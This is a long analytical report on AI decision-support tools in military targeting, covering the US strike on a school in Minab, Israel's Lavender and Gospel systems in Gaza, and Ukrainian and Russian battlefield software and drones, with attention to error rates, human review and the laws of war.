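Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has the strongest count because it identified people by name. It lists 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. The figure of 168 children plus 14 teachers probably comes from mistaking the total for the number of children. The Jerusalem Post cites a BBC report in which Iranian officials gave a total of 168, including around 110 children.

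### What US officials have acknowledged

The Pentagon has confirmed that it is investigating the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans would always make the final decisions. He didn't say how those tools had handled the school.

In May, Cooper told Congress that the school was "located on an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] cruise missile base" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Iran's foreign ministry called this a "baseless fabrication". Experts told the Post that even an active base would not make the school a lawful target. President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, but in July he said it was "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces had led to it. He doubted that anyone could ever establish what happened.

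The finding of US responsibility comes from anonymous sources who described a preliminary investigation to several news organisations in March. In one of the resulting reports, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), an official called the strike "colossal negligence". The reports agree, which makes the finding more credible, though some may rely on the same few sources. The Tomahawk video and the satellite pictures independently support US responsibility and the account of the school's history, but no comparable evidence supports the claim that warnings were ignored.

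A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April, which Central Command has held since. Cohen's sources also say that the military had not ordered the usual in-depth DIA review by early July, and they suspect senior leaders of trying to limit the damage. Another US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay happened because the failures went back years. This could be true, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon hasn't published even a summary.

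Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) cited officials involved in the inquiry as saying the military knew within hours that it was responsible. PressTV is Iranian state media, but a US official had told the Associated Press much the same. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

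Palantir declined to comment in March. It has since said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That is consistent with officials' statements about the database, but Palantir has an interest in being cleared, and outsiders can't check its claim without the system's records. Its statement also doesn't rule out that Maven worked as designed and still made a ten-year-old entry look current.

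### Old data, haste or trust in the software

Officials told The New York Times in March that the error was probably human and unlikely to have come from new technology. The history of the database supports their account. The Belgrade embassy bombing, long before Maven, had a similar cause. The CIA used outdated maps, and military planners assumed that the agency had verified the site.

Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. But software can only compare images if someone runs it on the right ones. The military already had image-comparison tools, and there is no public evidence that anyone used them here.

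Old data explain how the school got onto the target list, but not why it stayed there. Several people told the Post that, given the speed and scale of the campaign, older targets may not have been rechecked. One thought the number of targets could have overwhelmed the staff. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which leaves little time to look up a building's history.

However, the school was a fixed site, so staff could have checked it before the war. If a proper check takes an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week, and 125 analysts could check 5,000. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency responsible for satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands. The work looks feasible, provided commanders were willing to wait or to start with a shorter list. If haste was the cause, the important decision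 was probably made before the war began.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, does not accept time pressure as a defence. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career and that he could barely find people to do it in 2017. A shortage of specialists would make the hour-long check harder to organise than it appears from the arithmetic.

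The evidence for over-reliance on the software is weaker at present. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary assessment, the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but no public evidence shows that an officer approved the school as a target because Maven recommended it. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at Chatham House in London, worries that approval could become "a mere formality", which is a reasonable fear when software proposes thousands of targets.

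The reported alerts complicate the idea of automation bias, because commanders seem to have overruled a correct warning from the system. They may have trusted its labeling of the target as military but dismissed its warning about the label's age. The Vincennes crew made a similar mix of errors.

Officers can easily dismiss such a warning if it appears on most of the list. Suppose 0.5% of military sites change to civilian use each year. About 5% of ten-year-old entries would then be wrong, so an officer who ignored a warning on one of them would be right about 19 times out of 20. Ignoring the warnings on 1,000 such entries would leave about 50 civilian sites on the list.

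Former officials point to another possible cause, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's sharp cuts to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered the Pentagon to set up. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the center's work on updating no-strike lists, the records of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Bryant's account is first-hand and on the record, but it comes from someone who had lost an argument about policy, and nobody has shown that the update would have covered Minab before the strike.

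The strike most likely resulted from both an old entry that nobody corrected and a decision to go to war without rechecking it. Maven may have contributed indirectly, by letting the staff strike more targets in a day than they could verify.

Congress has not settled the matter. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for a hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants, including the role of AI. On 16 September the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a broader hearing, announced in its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio reported that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep control when software shortens the time to intervene. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon or Palantir, the two organisations that could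 say what happened inside the system.

### Which records would settle it

The military probably has most of the evidence it needs. Target databases and planning software normally record who changed an entry and when, and investigators have interviewed people involved in the strike.

| Explanation | What the records would show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Old data | The school was on a target list before Maven existed, and each reviewer relied on the same entry |
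| Haste | Staff rechecked similar sites when they had time, but stopped as the start of the war approached |
| Over-reliance | Officers with time to check accepted Maven's suggestion without opening the pictures |
| Cuts to civilian protection | The no-strike update was due to cover Minab before the office lost its staff |

The record of the alerts would be especially useful. If commanders overrode them for the whole list at once, the fault lies mainly with that order. If they rechecked most of the old targets and let a few through, investigators should ask what made the school look safe to approve. The records should also show whether Maven moved the school up the list. The software's ranking made no difference if commanders using the old planning methods would also have struck the school on the first day.

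Outsiders could learn a lot from the share of the first day's targets that someone had checked against recent pictures. The Pentagon could publish that figure without revealing any target. If it was 95%, the school was an unlucky exception, but if it was 20%, there may be other mistakes that nobody has found.

### Checks that could have caught the error

The easiest remedy would have been to connect the tool holding the 2019 note to the target database. An analyst had already done the difficult part, which was noticing the problem. More than six years before the war, the note could have triggered a hold on the entry until someone confirmed what the building was.

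A search of public maps and business listings would probably have identified the school too. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare every target with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to people. If 2% of 13,000 targets matched a school, clinic or similar site, analysts would have 260 to examine, which would take 130 hours at half an hour each. A match should prompt a review and not automatically remove the target, because an enemy could list a missile depot as a kindergarten.

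Software could also compare old and recent satellite pictures of every fixed site. In the process Albergotti describes, reviewers request this comparison only after they notice something odd, but a reviewer who sees one old picture with a military label may notice nothing. The software should detect changes like the new walls and entrances at Minab, although it would also flag many harmless building projects.

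The reported alerts would have been more effective if they had blocked an old target from being added to a strike list until an analyst attached a recent picture and recorded what it showed. Commanders will sometimes need to override such a block, for example when a missile is about to launch. A fixed building on a planned list is rarely that urgent, so the override could require a written reason for each target.

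Bryant told The Intercept that targeting staff should also look at a site as close to real time as possible and assess the civilians nearby. On a school morning, a drone or a fresh satellite picture might have shown children in the yard. This check takes the most resources, and it would have been difficult over a defended country on the first day of a war. Commanders could reserve it for sites that an earlier check had flagged.

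Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, but searching a map for a target chosen before the war seems practical. Requiring another officer to sign the approval would have been even easier, but that officer would have read the same database entry.

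## Israel's Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The school in Minab was a building on a target list with an outdated label. In Gaza, the Israeli military has used software to help find people as well as buildings to attack. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, describes a program that marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It did so during the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. The officers knew that roughly 10% of the program's results were wrong, and one of them spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike.

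The military denies using AI to identify militants and calls Lavender a database. Later reporting supports parts of both accounts. It also indicates that the rules commanders set played a large role, especially the limit on how many civilians an officer could risk killing in each strike.

### Buildings and people

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects for an analyst to investigate. Its data include drone footage, intercepted communications and records of people's movements, according to RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*. In 2019 the military created a targeting directorate to build a large stock of targets before any war began. By 2022 the chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said that the directorate identified as many targets in a month as it once had in a year, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). OPB's *Israel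 is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023.

Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, according to +972. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the target list and alerted officers when one of them seemed to have entered the family home, which the air force could then bomb. Lavender's role overlaps with Gospel's, because Gospel reportedly also proposed the homes of suspected militants as targets.

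Mistakes about people are harder to catch than mistakes about buildings. An analyst who doubts that a building is a rocket workshop can look for deliveries or launches. Membership of an armed group may produce no visible evidence, so the analyst has to infer it from whom a person calls and where their phone goes.

### How software scores a person

The military has not published Lavender's method, but +972's description fits a common technique. Developers record features, such as contacts and phone use, of people they have labelled as militants. The software identifies which features are much more common among these people than among others. It then checks the whole population for those features and combines them into a score for each person.

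+972 takes its examples of features from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book doesn't mention Lavender by name.

A hypothetical calculation shows how such features combine. Suppose 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people are militants, so the odds that a random person is a militant are about 1 to 57. If sharing a group with a known militant is 15 times as common among militants as among others, this feature raises the odds to 15 to 57. Frequent phone changes might multiply the odds by three and frequent moves by four. A person with all three features would then have odds of 180 to 57, or a probability of about 76%, of being a militant.

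Those multipliers come from peacetime. Once bombing has driven most families from their homes, civilians also move often and swap phones, so the last two features barely help distinguish militants from civilians. The true probability falls to about 21%, but software using the old multipliers will still show 76%. One of +972's sources said Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war.

The training labels can also be wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the examples of Hamas operatives included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants. Software trained on a rescue worker's calling pattern will tend to flag other rescue workers. If the people who test it use the same loose definition of an operative, they will count those results as correct.

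### What happens when the threshold moves

Someone must choose a threshold to turn people's scores into a list of suspects. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified as Colonel Yoav, described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants. He said staff then "determine the threshold". A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets.

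The table continues the invented example of 40,000 militants. Its middle row uses +972's figures, and the other two rows use made-up figures to show the trade-off.

| Threshold | People marked | Militants marked | Civilians wrongly marked | Militants missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 | 14,700 | 300 (2%) | 25,300 |
| Middle | 37,000 | 33,300 | 3,700 (10%) | 6,700 |
| Low | 55,000 | 36,000 | 19,000 (35%) | 4,000 |

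Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 18,000 names, of which 15,300 are civilians. The error rate among the added names is therefore 85%, compared with 35% for the whole list. An accuracy test at one threshold is a poor guide to the error rate among the people a lower threshold adds.

+972 reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of Lavender's results and found 90% of them accurate. It reports that the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone means the true error rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 misidentified people on a list of 37,000.

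The checkers' definition of accuracy matters more. +972 describes the test as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", which could include a police officer or a clerk. Elsewhere, it treats the remaining 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. If the checkers used the broader definition, more than 10% of the list may have been unlawful targets.

The 90% figure is also surprisingly high for such a low base rate. To reach it with 40,000 militants in the population, Lavender would have to wrongly mark only about one non-militant in 600. At the 5% false-alarm rate of the rocket-launcher example, it would wrongly mark 113,000 people.

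### Reviewing 37,000 people in 206 hours

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and 10% of the results were wrong, it misidentified 3,700 people. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per person would take about 206 hours, or just over two days for ten officers working ten hours a day.

These figures don't show how many misidentified people Israeli forces killed. The list peaked at 37,000 people, but how many of them the military attacked is not public, and B. gave the 20-second figure for his own work. +972's sources also give different timelines. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, which would mean it was ending just as the army approved the unchecked lists. Another said the tracking software received the full list some weeks later.

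B. used the 20 seconds to check whether the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. The army assumed that the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women, so a woman's voice suggested a mistake. If a fifth of the 3,700 misidentified people were women, a perfect check would remove those 740 women and leave 2,960 men.

Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name and nickname as a militant. Checking that the target was male could not catch these errors when the person flagged was a man. B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. A male user would pass the check, and the air force could then bomb him at home with his family.

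A longer review could catch some of these errors. An analyst could compare the voice with an older recording of the militant, or listen for evidence of what the person does. Spending an hour on each of the 37,000 names would take 300 analysts about 12 days, working ten hours a day. The military had hundreds of intelligence officers looking for targets, though they had other work and some names would take more than an hour. Such a review would have slowed the bombing considerably, but it doesn't look impossible.

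### The military's denial and the officers' accounts

In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military denied having an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said that Lavender cross-references existing intelligence and is not a list of people whom forces may attack.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) later published a longer description of its procedures. A trained analyst must examine the evidence and identify the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. Neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

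The denial is hard to reconcile with the lecture in which Colonel Yoav, a serving officer, described software that predicts who is a militant. He may have meant a different system, or one that feeds its results into the database.

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation with more than 100 interviews, offers better evidence of how officers used Lavender. Sixteen soldiers and officials said Israel had long kept databases, including one code-named Lavender, of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. Their account is closer to the military's description of Lavender than to +972's.

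At least eight officers said the amount of verification varied between units. Some officers confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military told the newspaper that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

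*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) tries to reconcile the accounts by suggesting that Lavender was built to store intelligence about people of interest, but that some personnel may have used it to validate targets. This is the most plausible explanation so far. Tired officers may not have followed the written procedure in October 2023, and the accounts of three officers may not reflect what every unit did.

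### The rules that commanders accepted

At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the high command authorized mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached ten. Kingsley reports that the air force used up much of its stock of vetted targets within days, and that superiors encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a set number of new targets each day.

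The casualty limit probably mattered more than the identification errors. Suppose the air force bombs 100 alleged junior militants at home and each strike kills 15 bystanders, the limit B. recalled from the first week. If ten of the targets are misidentified, 1,510 civilians die. Perfect identification would prevent ten of the strikes and save 160 civilians. Lowering the limit to five, with the same ten errors, would save 1,000.

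Even the limits depended on a poor estimate of who was inside. Officers often assumed that a building's residents had fled at the same rate as the rest of the neighbourhood, which they judged from mobile phone activity. Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, so many people could not charge their phones. A crowded building could therefore look empty. According to Kingsley, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model.

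The software still matters. A limit of 20 civilians allows far more deaths when officers have thousands of targets than when they have 50, and investigating each person the old way could not have produced thousands in a few weeks. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, makes this argument in The Jerusalem Post, blaming the higher death toll on lower standards combined with faster targeting and doubtful accuracy. The newspaper also reports that senior Israeli officers debated whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny.

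The Israeli military says the tools have reduced harm to civilians and made its officers' work more accurate, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald. That could be true of an individual strike, since an analyst who sees more sources may notice a mistake. Total harm can still rise if the tools let the military carry out many more strikes.

### What the law requires of a commander

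The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. Attackers may target members of an organised armed group and civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, but working for a Hamas-run ministry does not by itself make someone a lawful target. If the people who compiled the training data counted civil defence workers as militants, they made a legal judgement that later reviewers were not asked to reconsider.

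The law doesn't set a maximum error rate. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Israel has not joined that treaty, but many of the treaty's rules bind states as customary law. An average accuracy of 90% doesn't settle the doubt about any one person, because someone with a score just above the threshold is much less likely to be a militant than someone with a score of 99.

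Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which requires a judgement about each strike. +972's sources describe a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for every junior militant, applied without this judgement, while the military says it assesses every strike individually. A ceiling of 20 civilian deaths is not in itself unlawful, but it would be unlawful to treat it as permission to kill 20 civilians for any target.

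Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, including checking that the target is lawful. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* uses Lavender to argue that this duty applies at every stage, from deciding who legally counts as a target to classifying people and locating them. Some precautions don't depend on the person who reviews the result. For example, developers could remove civil defence workers from the training data and retest the software after a mass displacement.

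Locating a target can go wrong even if the identification is right. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a man who handled money for Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked his location. Kingsley reports that the man was no longer there and that the strike killed two women. The software could withhold a target if nobody had confirmed the location within the past hour.

Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable person in that position would have concluded from the information available, so an honest mistake is not necessarily a crime. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, apply this standard to decision-support tools. They conclude that a commander must stop using a tool once there is reasonable doubt about its reliability, even if superiors have ordered its use. They also say an Israeli commander could not avoid blame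 for civilian deaths by citing a recommendation from Gospel.

A commander who knows only that a tool is "90% accurate" knows too little to rely on it. They would also need to know what the testers counted as correct, which threshold they used and whether conditions have changed since the test. Above all, they would need to know which errors the tool commonly makes and whether the remaining checks can catch them.

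The argument that reliance on Lavender broke the law is strongest on this last point. If officers knew that phones often changed hands and kept using a check that could only distinguish men from women, they can hardly call the resulting deaths unforeseeable. The argument depends on +972's account being right. A junior officer who had heard only the 90% figure would have a better defence than the people who approved the procedure.

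Others, including experts interviewed for +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attribute the deaths to human policy and deliberate decisions. One officer in the original investigation described adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. B. defended the statistical approach as more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a fair point about human bias, but nobody can tell whether Lavender did better without an error rate for analysts working under the same pressure.

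The argument that reliance on Lavender was unlawful is compatible with the argument that human policy was to blame. Software has no legal duties, so a finding of unlawful reliance would be against the people who chose the threshold, approved the lists or ordered the strikes. Blaming human policy does not excuse the use of a poorly tested tool, because using it was part of the policy.

### What has emerged since 2025

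The IDF updated its description of the tools on 19 October 2026 and still says the claims that they select targets autonomously and that forces use them to strike unlawfully are "completely false". The description does not include an error rate, the number of people listed in Lavender or a typical review time.

The wider use of shared military data is better documented. Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* describes the information systems Israel used in its 2026 campaign in Iran and Lebanon. Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the military's Matzpen unit, said everyone from headquarters to pilots and soldiers at the front now uses the same system with the same data. A wrong entry can reach all of them at once. The article doesn't establish that Lavender was used in the campaign.

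Legal scholars have proposed better training and records. An article in *JUSTICE* recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise when a system is behaving abnormally, and warns that software that can't explain its results may hinder investigations. Investigators could still learn a good deal without a full explanation of each score if they had the score and threshold on the day of a strike, the evidence the analyst opened and the time spent on it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

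## Battlefield software and drones in the Russia–Ukraine war

In Ukraine, soldiers at the front enter much of the targeting data themselves by marking enemy positions on a phone or tablet, whereas intelligence staff supplied most of it in Gaza. Ukraine's best-known programs are Delta, which is a shared digital map, and Kropyva and GIS Arta, which send targets to artillery. Russia is introducing a system called Svod that resembles Delta. Most of the figures on how well these tools work come from the two governments or from manufacturers, and outsiders can check few of them.

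### How a sighting becomes a shared target

Volunteers started Delta in 2016 to show troops in eastern Ukraine where the enemy was. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, written in late 2024, describes a larger system, in which staff in eight centres along the front combine data from scouts, drone crews, fixed cameras, sensors and satellites. Each object on the map comes with a type, a picture and details of its source, so a gunner who doubts that a blurred shape is a howitzer can contact the person who reported it.

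Delta keeps every entry, which helps analysts study enemy movements. But users have to check how old a marker is, since a howitzer can move within minutes of firing. By mid-2026 troops were adding more than 8 million objects a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. That is about three a second, too many for any headquarters to check.

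Another volunteer group, Army SOS, developed Kropyva in 2014 for artillery crews. According to the blog HelloUA (2024), a scout enters a target's coordinates and the nearest battery receives them. Kropyva also calculates how to aim, allowing for factors such as wind. It exchanges data with Delta, though in 2024 the two were not fully integrated. In August 2025 Ukraine's defence minister ordered all levels of the armed forces to use Delta and said it would become "the only source for all data exchange", Janes reported.

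The GIS Arta software matches targets to artillery batteries. Batteries mark themselves as available, much as taxi drivers do in an app, and a user who selects a target sees which batteries can reach it. New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) explains that the software also considers ammunition, so it might assign a mortar to soldiers in the open and a howitzer to a vehicle. Suppose a scout reports a parked truck. One battery is close but has only mortars, a second is on the move, and a third has howitzers in range. The software highlights the third battery, but it cannot determine whether the truck is carrying shells or civilians.

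Drone crews schedule their flights in Delta's Mission Control module, entering the time, place and purpose of each one so that two teams don't fly to the same target or compete for a radio frequency. Higher headquarters can assign each unit a zone and manage flight paths, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025). Which team attacks a target therefore depends partly on whose zone the target is in and who has a drone ready.

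### One strike, step by step

CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* gives the most detailed public description of a complete strike using Glaz/Groza, a Russian system that links drone crews to artillery. Glaz runs on the drone's remote controller and Groza on a tablet or laptop. In the table's example, the crew has found a howitzer under some trees.

| Step | Software | People | Reported time |
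|---|---|---|---|
| Find | None needed, though some tools flag vehicles in video | The pilot searches and recognises the howitzer | None |
| Mark | Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to Groza | The pilot puts the crosshair on the howitzer and clicks | "Immediately" |
| Calculate | Groza works out the range, direction and gun elevation | None | Automatic |
| Decide | None | The fire direction officer sends the mission to the guns | None |
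| Fire | None | The gun crew aims, loads and fires | About a minute from receiving the coordinates |
| Correct | Groza converts the miss into new aiming data | The pilot moves the crosshair to where the shell landed | None |

The one-minute figure comes from a Russian gunner quoted on a state news site in *Боец рассказал, сколько времени нужно артиллеристам ВС РФ для поражения цели* (Popov, 2026). CSIS reports that the time for the whole process fell from hours to a few minutes. New America reports a time of as little as 30 to 45 seconds for GIS Arta, but this runs only from acquiring the target to assigning the fire mission and excludes firing the shell and its flight to the target.

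Nobody has published how long the officer takes to decide, although this is the step where a person could notice that a supposed howitzer is a farm machine. For Lavender, at least one officer estimated 20 seconds.

Officers are under pressure to hurry because a target may move before they fire. If a howitzer has a 10% chance of leaving each minute, the chance that it is still there is about 73% after three minutes but only 4% after half an hour. Faster calculation can give the officer time to check the target again before it leaves, or it can just make the guns fire sooner.

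### Speed, accuracy and scale in the official figures

Ukraine's government says Delta's AI detects equipment in 2.2 seconds on average, with 70% accuracy for "unique units", according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*. Like the 60% reported for Maven, the 70% figure alone doesn't show how many alerts are false. The CSIS study says Avengers, the program that detects the equipment, can tell decoys from real targets, but gives no error rate.

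Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that confirmed drone hits recorded in Delta rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. The count includes shelters and enemy drones as well as soldiers and vehicles, and units earn rewards for recorded hits. Better software, more drones and more thorough reporting may all have contributed to the rise.

The ministry's totals also don't match. It counts 820,000 reports of results over the past year. Even if the monthly total had stayed at its January level until May, the first half of 2026 would account for about 730,000, leaving 90,000 for the second half of 2025. But the government had already announced 130,000 verified targets for two months in late summer and autumn 2025. The totals presumably cover different things.

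Manufacturers' claims are weaker still. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* (2026) reports that the developer of KRIP-A, a Ukrainian artillery program, says it cuts the cost of hitting a target by about 30%. That figure is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which guns, targets and crews the developer compared.

Germany's decision to adopt Delta is better evidence that the system is useful. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to use it (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*). But it will not get access to Ukraine's combat data, so any image recognition that depends on Ukrainian footage may not work as well for German forces.

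### What is known about Svod

Russia's earlier tactical command system cost hundreds of millions of roubles and never became a working tool for infantry. In Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Эксперт Леонков* (2026), the analyst Alexei Leonkov partly blames the system's complexity, since it required the army to re-equip everything from armoured vehicles to radios. CSIS adds that its data links were unreliable and easily jammed. When the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced Svod in August 2025, it was unclear whether Svod was new or a reworking of older projects.

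Dmitry Shcherbinin, a deputy defence minister, has since described Svod in a Kommersant interview by Sotak (2026), *ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства*. He said that all six Russian force groupings in the war were using it "to some extent" by September 2026, which could mean anything from a few battalions to most of a grouping. Svod gives troops information about the battlefield and lets neighbouring units exchange targets, and even privates can use it. Shcherbinin said it does not automate command.

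According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Минобороны РФ* (2026), General Konstantin Nechaev, who commands one of the groupings, went further in July and said that Svod had made automated strikes possible. He also said that the units using it had only good things to say, which is a reason to discount the report. Both officials may be right if "automated" refers to calculations like Groza's, but software that also chose the targets would be a very different system.

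NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, a short study by a NATO-accredited centre for command and control, concludes from public reports that Russia's Svod system mainly filters data and ranks targets. This is the most plausible account, though the study's author had no access to the system. Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that their army was 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones. Their admission is more credible than official praise, but it predates Svod.

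### When the link fails

Many attack drones carry a camera, and the pilot steers by the video until the drone hits the target. A jammer drowns out the radio signals between the pilot and the drone. Hills and buildings can also block the signals as the drone descends, so the link often fails just before impact.

Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) describes Ukrainian "Hornet" drones that can strike up to 100 km beyond the front. An operator selects the target through a chain of radio relays. The drone then steers itself over the last few hundred metres, using terminal guidance that matches images from its camera.

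At 100 km/h, a drone covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds. If the link has failed, the operator can't call off the attack in that time, even if a soldier drops his rifle or an ambulance pulls up beside the target. If jamming forced the operator to hand over control to the software 3 km away, the drone would fly without operator control for nearly two minutes, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 km. The software may be able to follow a moving vehicle, but it can't reassess whether attacking it is still justified. With a submerged vehicle out of contact, the operator can't intervene for hours.

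Jamming therefore forces operators to judge earlier, before they hand over control, whether the drone could confuse the target with something nearby and who might arrive before it hits. Ukrainian crews often record enemy jamming in Mission Control so that the next crew can choose a route where the link lasts longer.

Crews can also maintain their link to the drone. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that Russian developers began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to drones on a large scale. These methods leave the decision with a person until impact, whereas terminal guidance takes over before then.

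A drone that also finds its own target goes well beyond decision support, because the last human decision may be where to send it. Russia has probably used one, the V2U, in combat and kept developing it despite civilian casualties, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. (US policy on terminal guidance, where a person does choose the target, is a separate matter.)

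Jamming can also cut troops off from the shared map. Delta's servers are abroad, which protects them from Russian missiles, and troops at the front reach them largely through Starlink. A battery that loses its connection has to rely on increasingly outdated information about where the enemy is and, more dangerously, where its own side is.

### Initiative at the front or control from headquarters

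Supporters of shared software argue that it lets junior units act on their own initiative. A platoon that can see the same map as its brigade doesn't have to wait for someone to describe the situation, and a scout can send a target straight to a nearby battery. The 2022 article *Ukraine Conflict* calls GIS Arta a decentralised system for this reason. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* describes Svod as partly a response to Russian officers' failure to make timely decisions, and says it is intended to help lower-level units react faster.

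But a general can open the same map. Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and Mission Control produces dashboards for every level from company to General Staff. If 6,600 recorded hits a day were spread evenly over 100 brigades, each brigade would record a hit about every 22 minutes. If every hit took three missions, each brigade would carry out a mission about every seven minutes. A brigade commander with enough screens could try to supervise them all, which was impossible when reports arrived by voice hours later.

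Some central control is also necessary. Two drone teams that want the same frequency can't always resolve the conflict themselves, and a unit that jams an enemy drone may bring down a friendly one. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* makes the general point that splitting a force into many small parts increases the work of coordinating them. Both armies have built tools for reserving frequencies and planning flights.

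Evidence from the war suggests that shared software has moved some decisions down the chain of command and others up. Low-level units can choose and attack a single target, since a process that takes seconds or minutes leaves little time to ask a distant headquarters. Control over zones, flight paths and the measurement of results has moved to higher levels. Mulko (2026) reports in *В группировке войск "Центр" доложили Белоусову о работе системы "Свод"* that, in Russia, Belousov ordered developers to make Svod assess drone crews more precisely.

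Ukraine's reward scheme lets the ministry influence which targets crews choose without ordering strikes. If a tank earns a crew more than a supply truck, the crew has a reason to attack the tank even when its brigade would rather stop the truck.

Neither army publishes how often senior commanders overrule a crew, so the claim that they interfere in every engagement remains unproven. The war does give them practical reasons not to interfere. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* describes how Russian drones systematically search for Ukrainian command posts and drone pilots. If one headquarters approves every attack, destroying it or cutting its connection could stop them all, unless crews already know which targets they may attack without approval.

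## Language models as advisers in simulated crises

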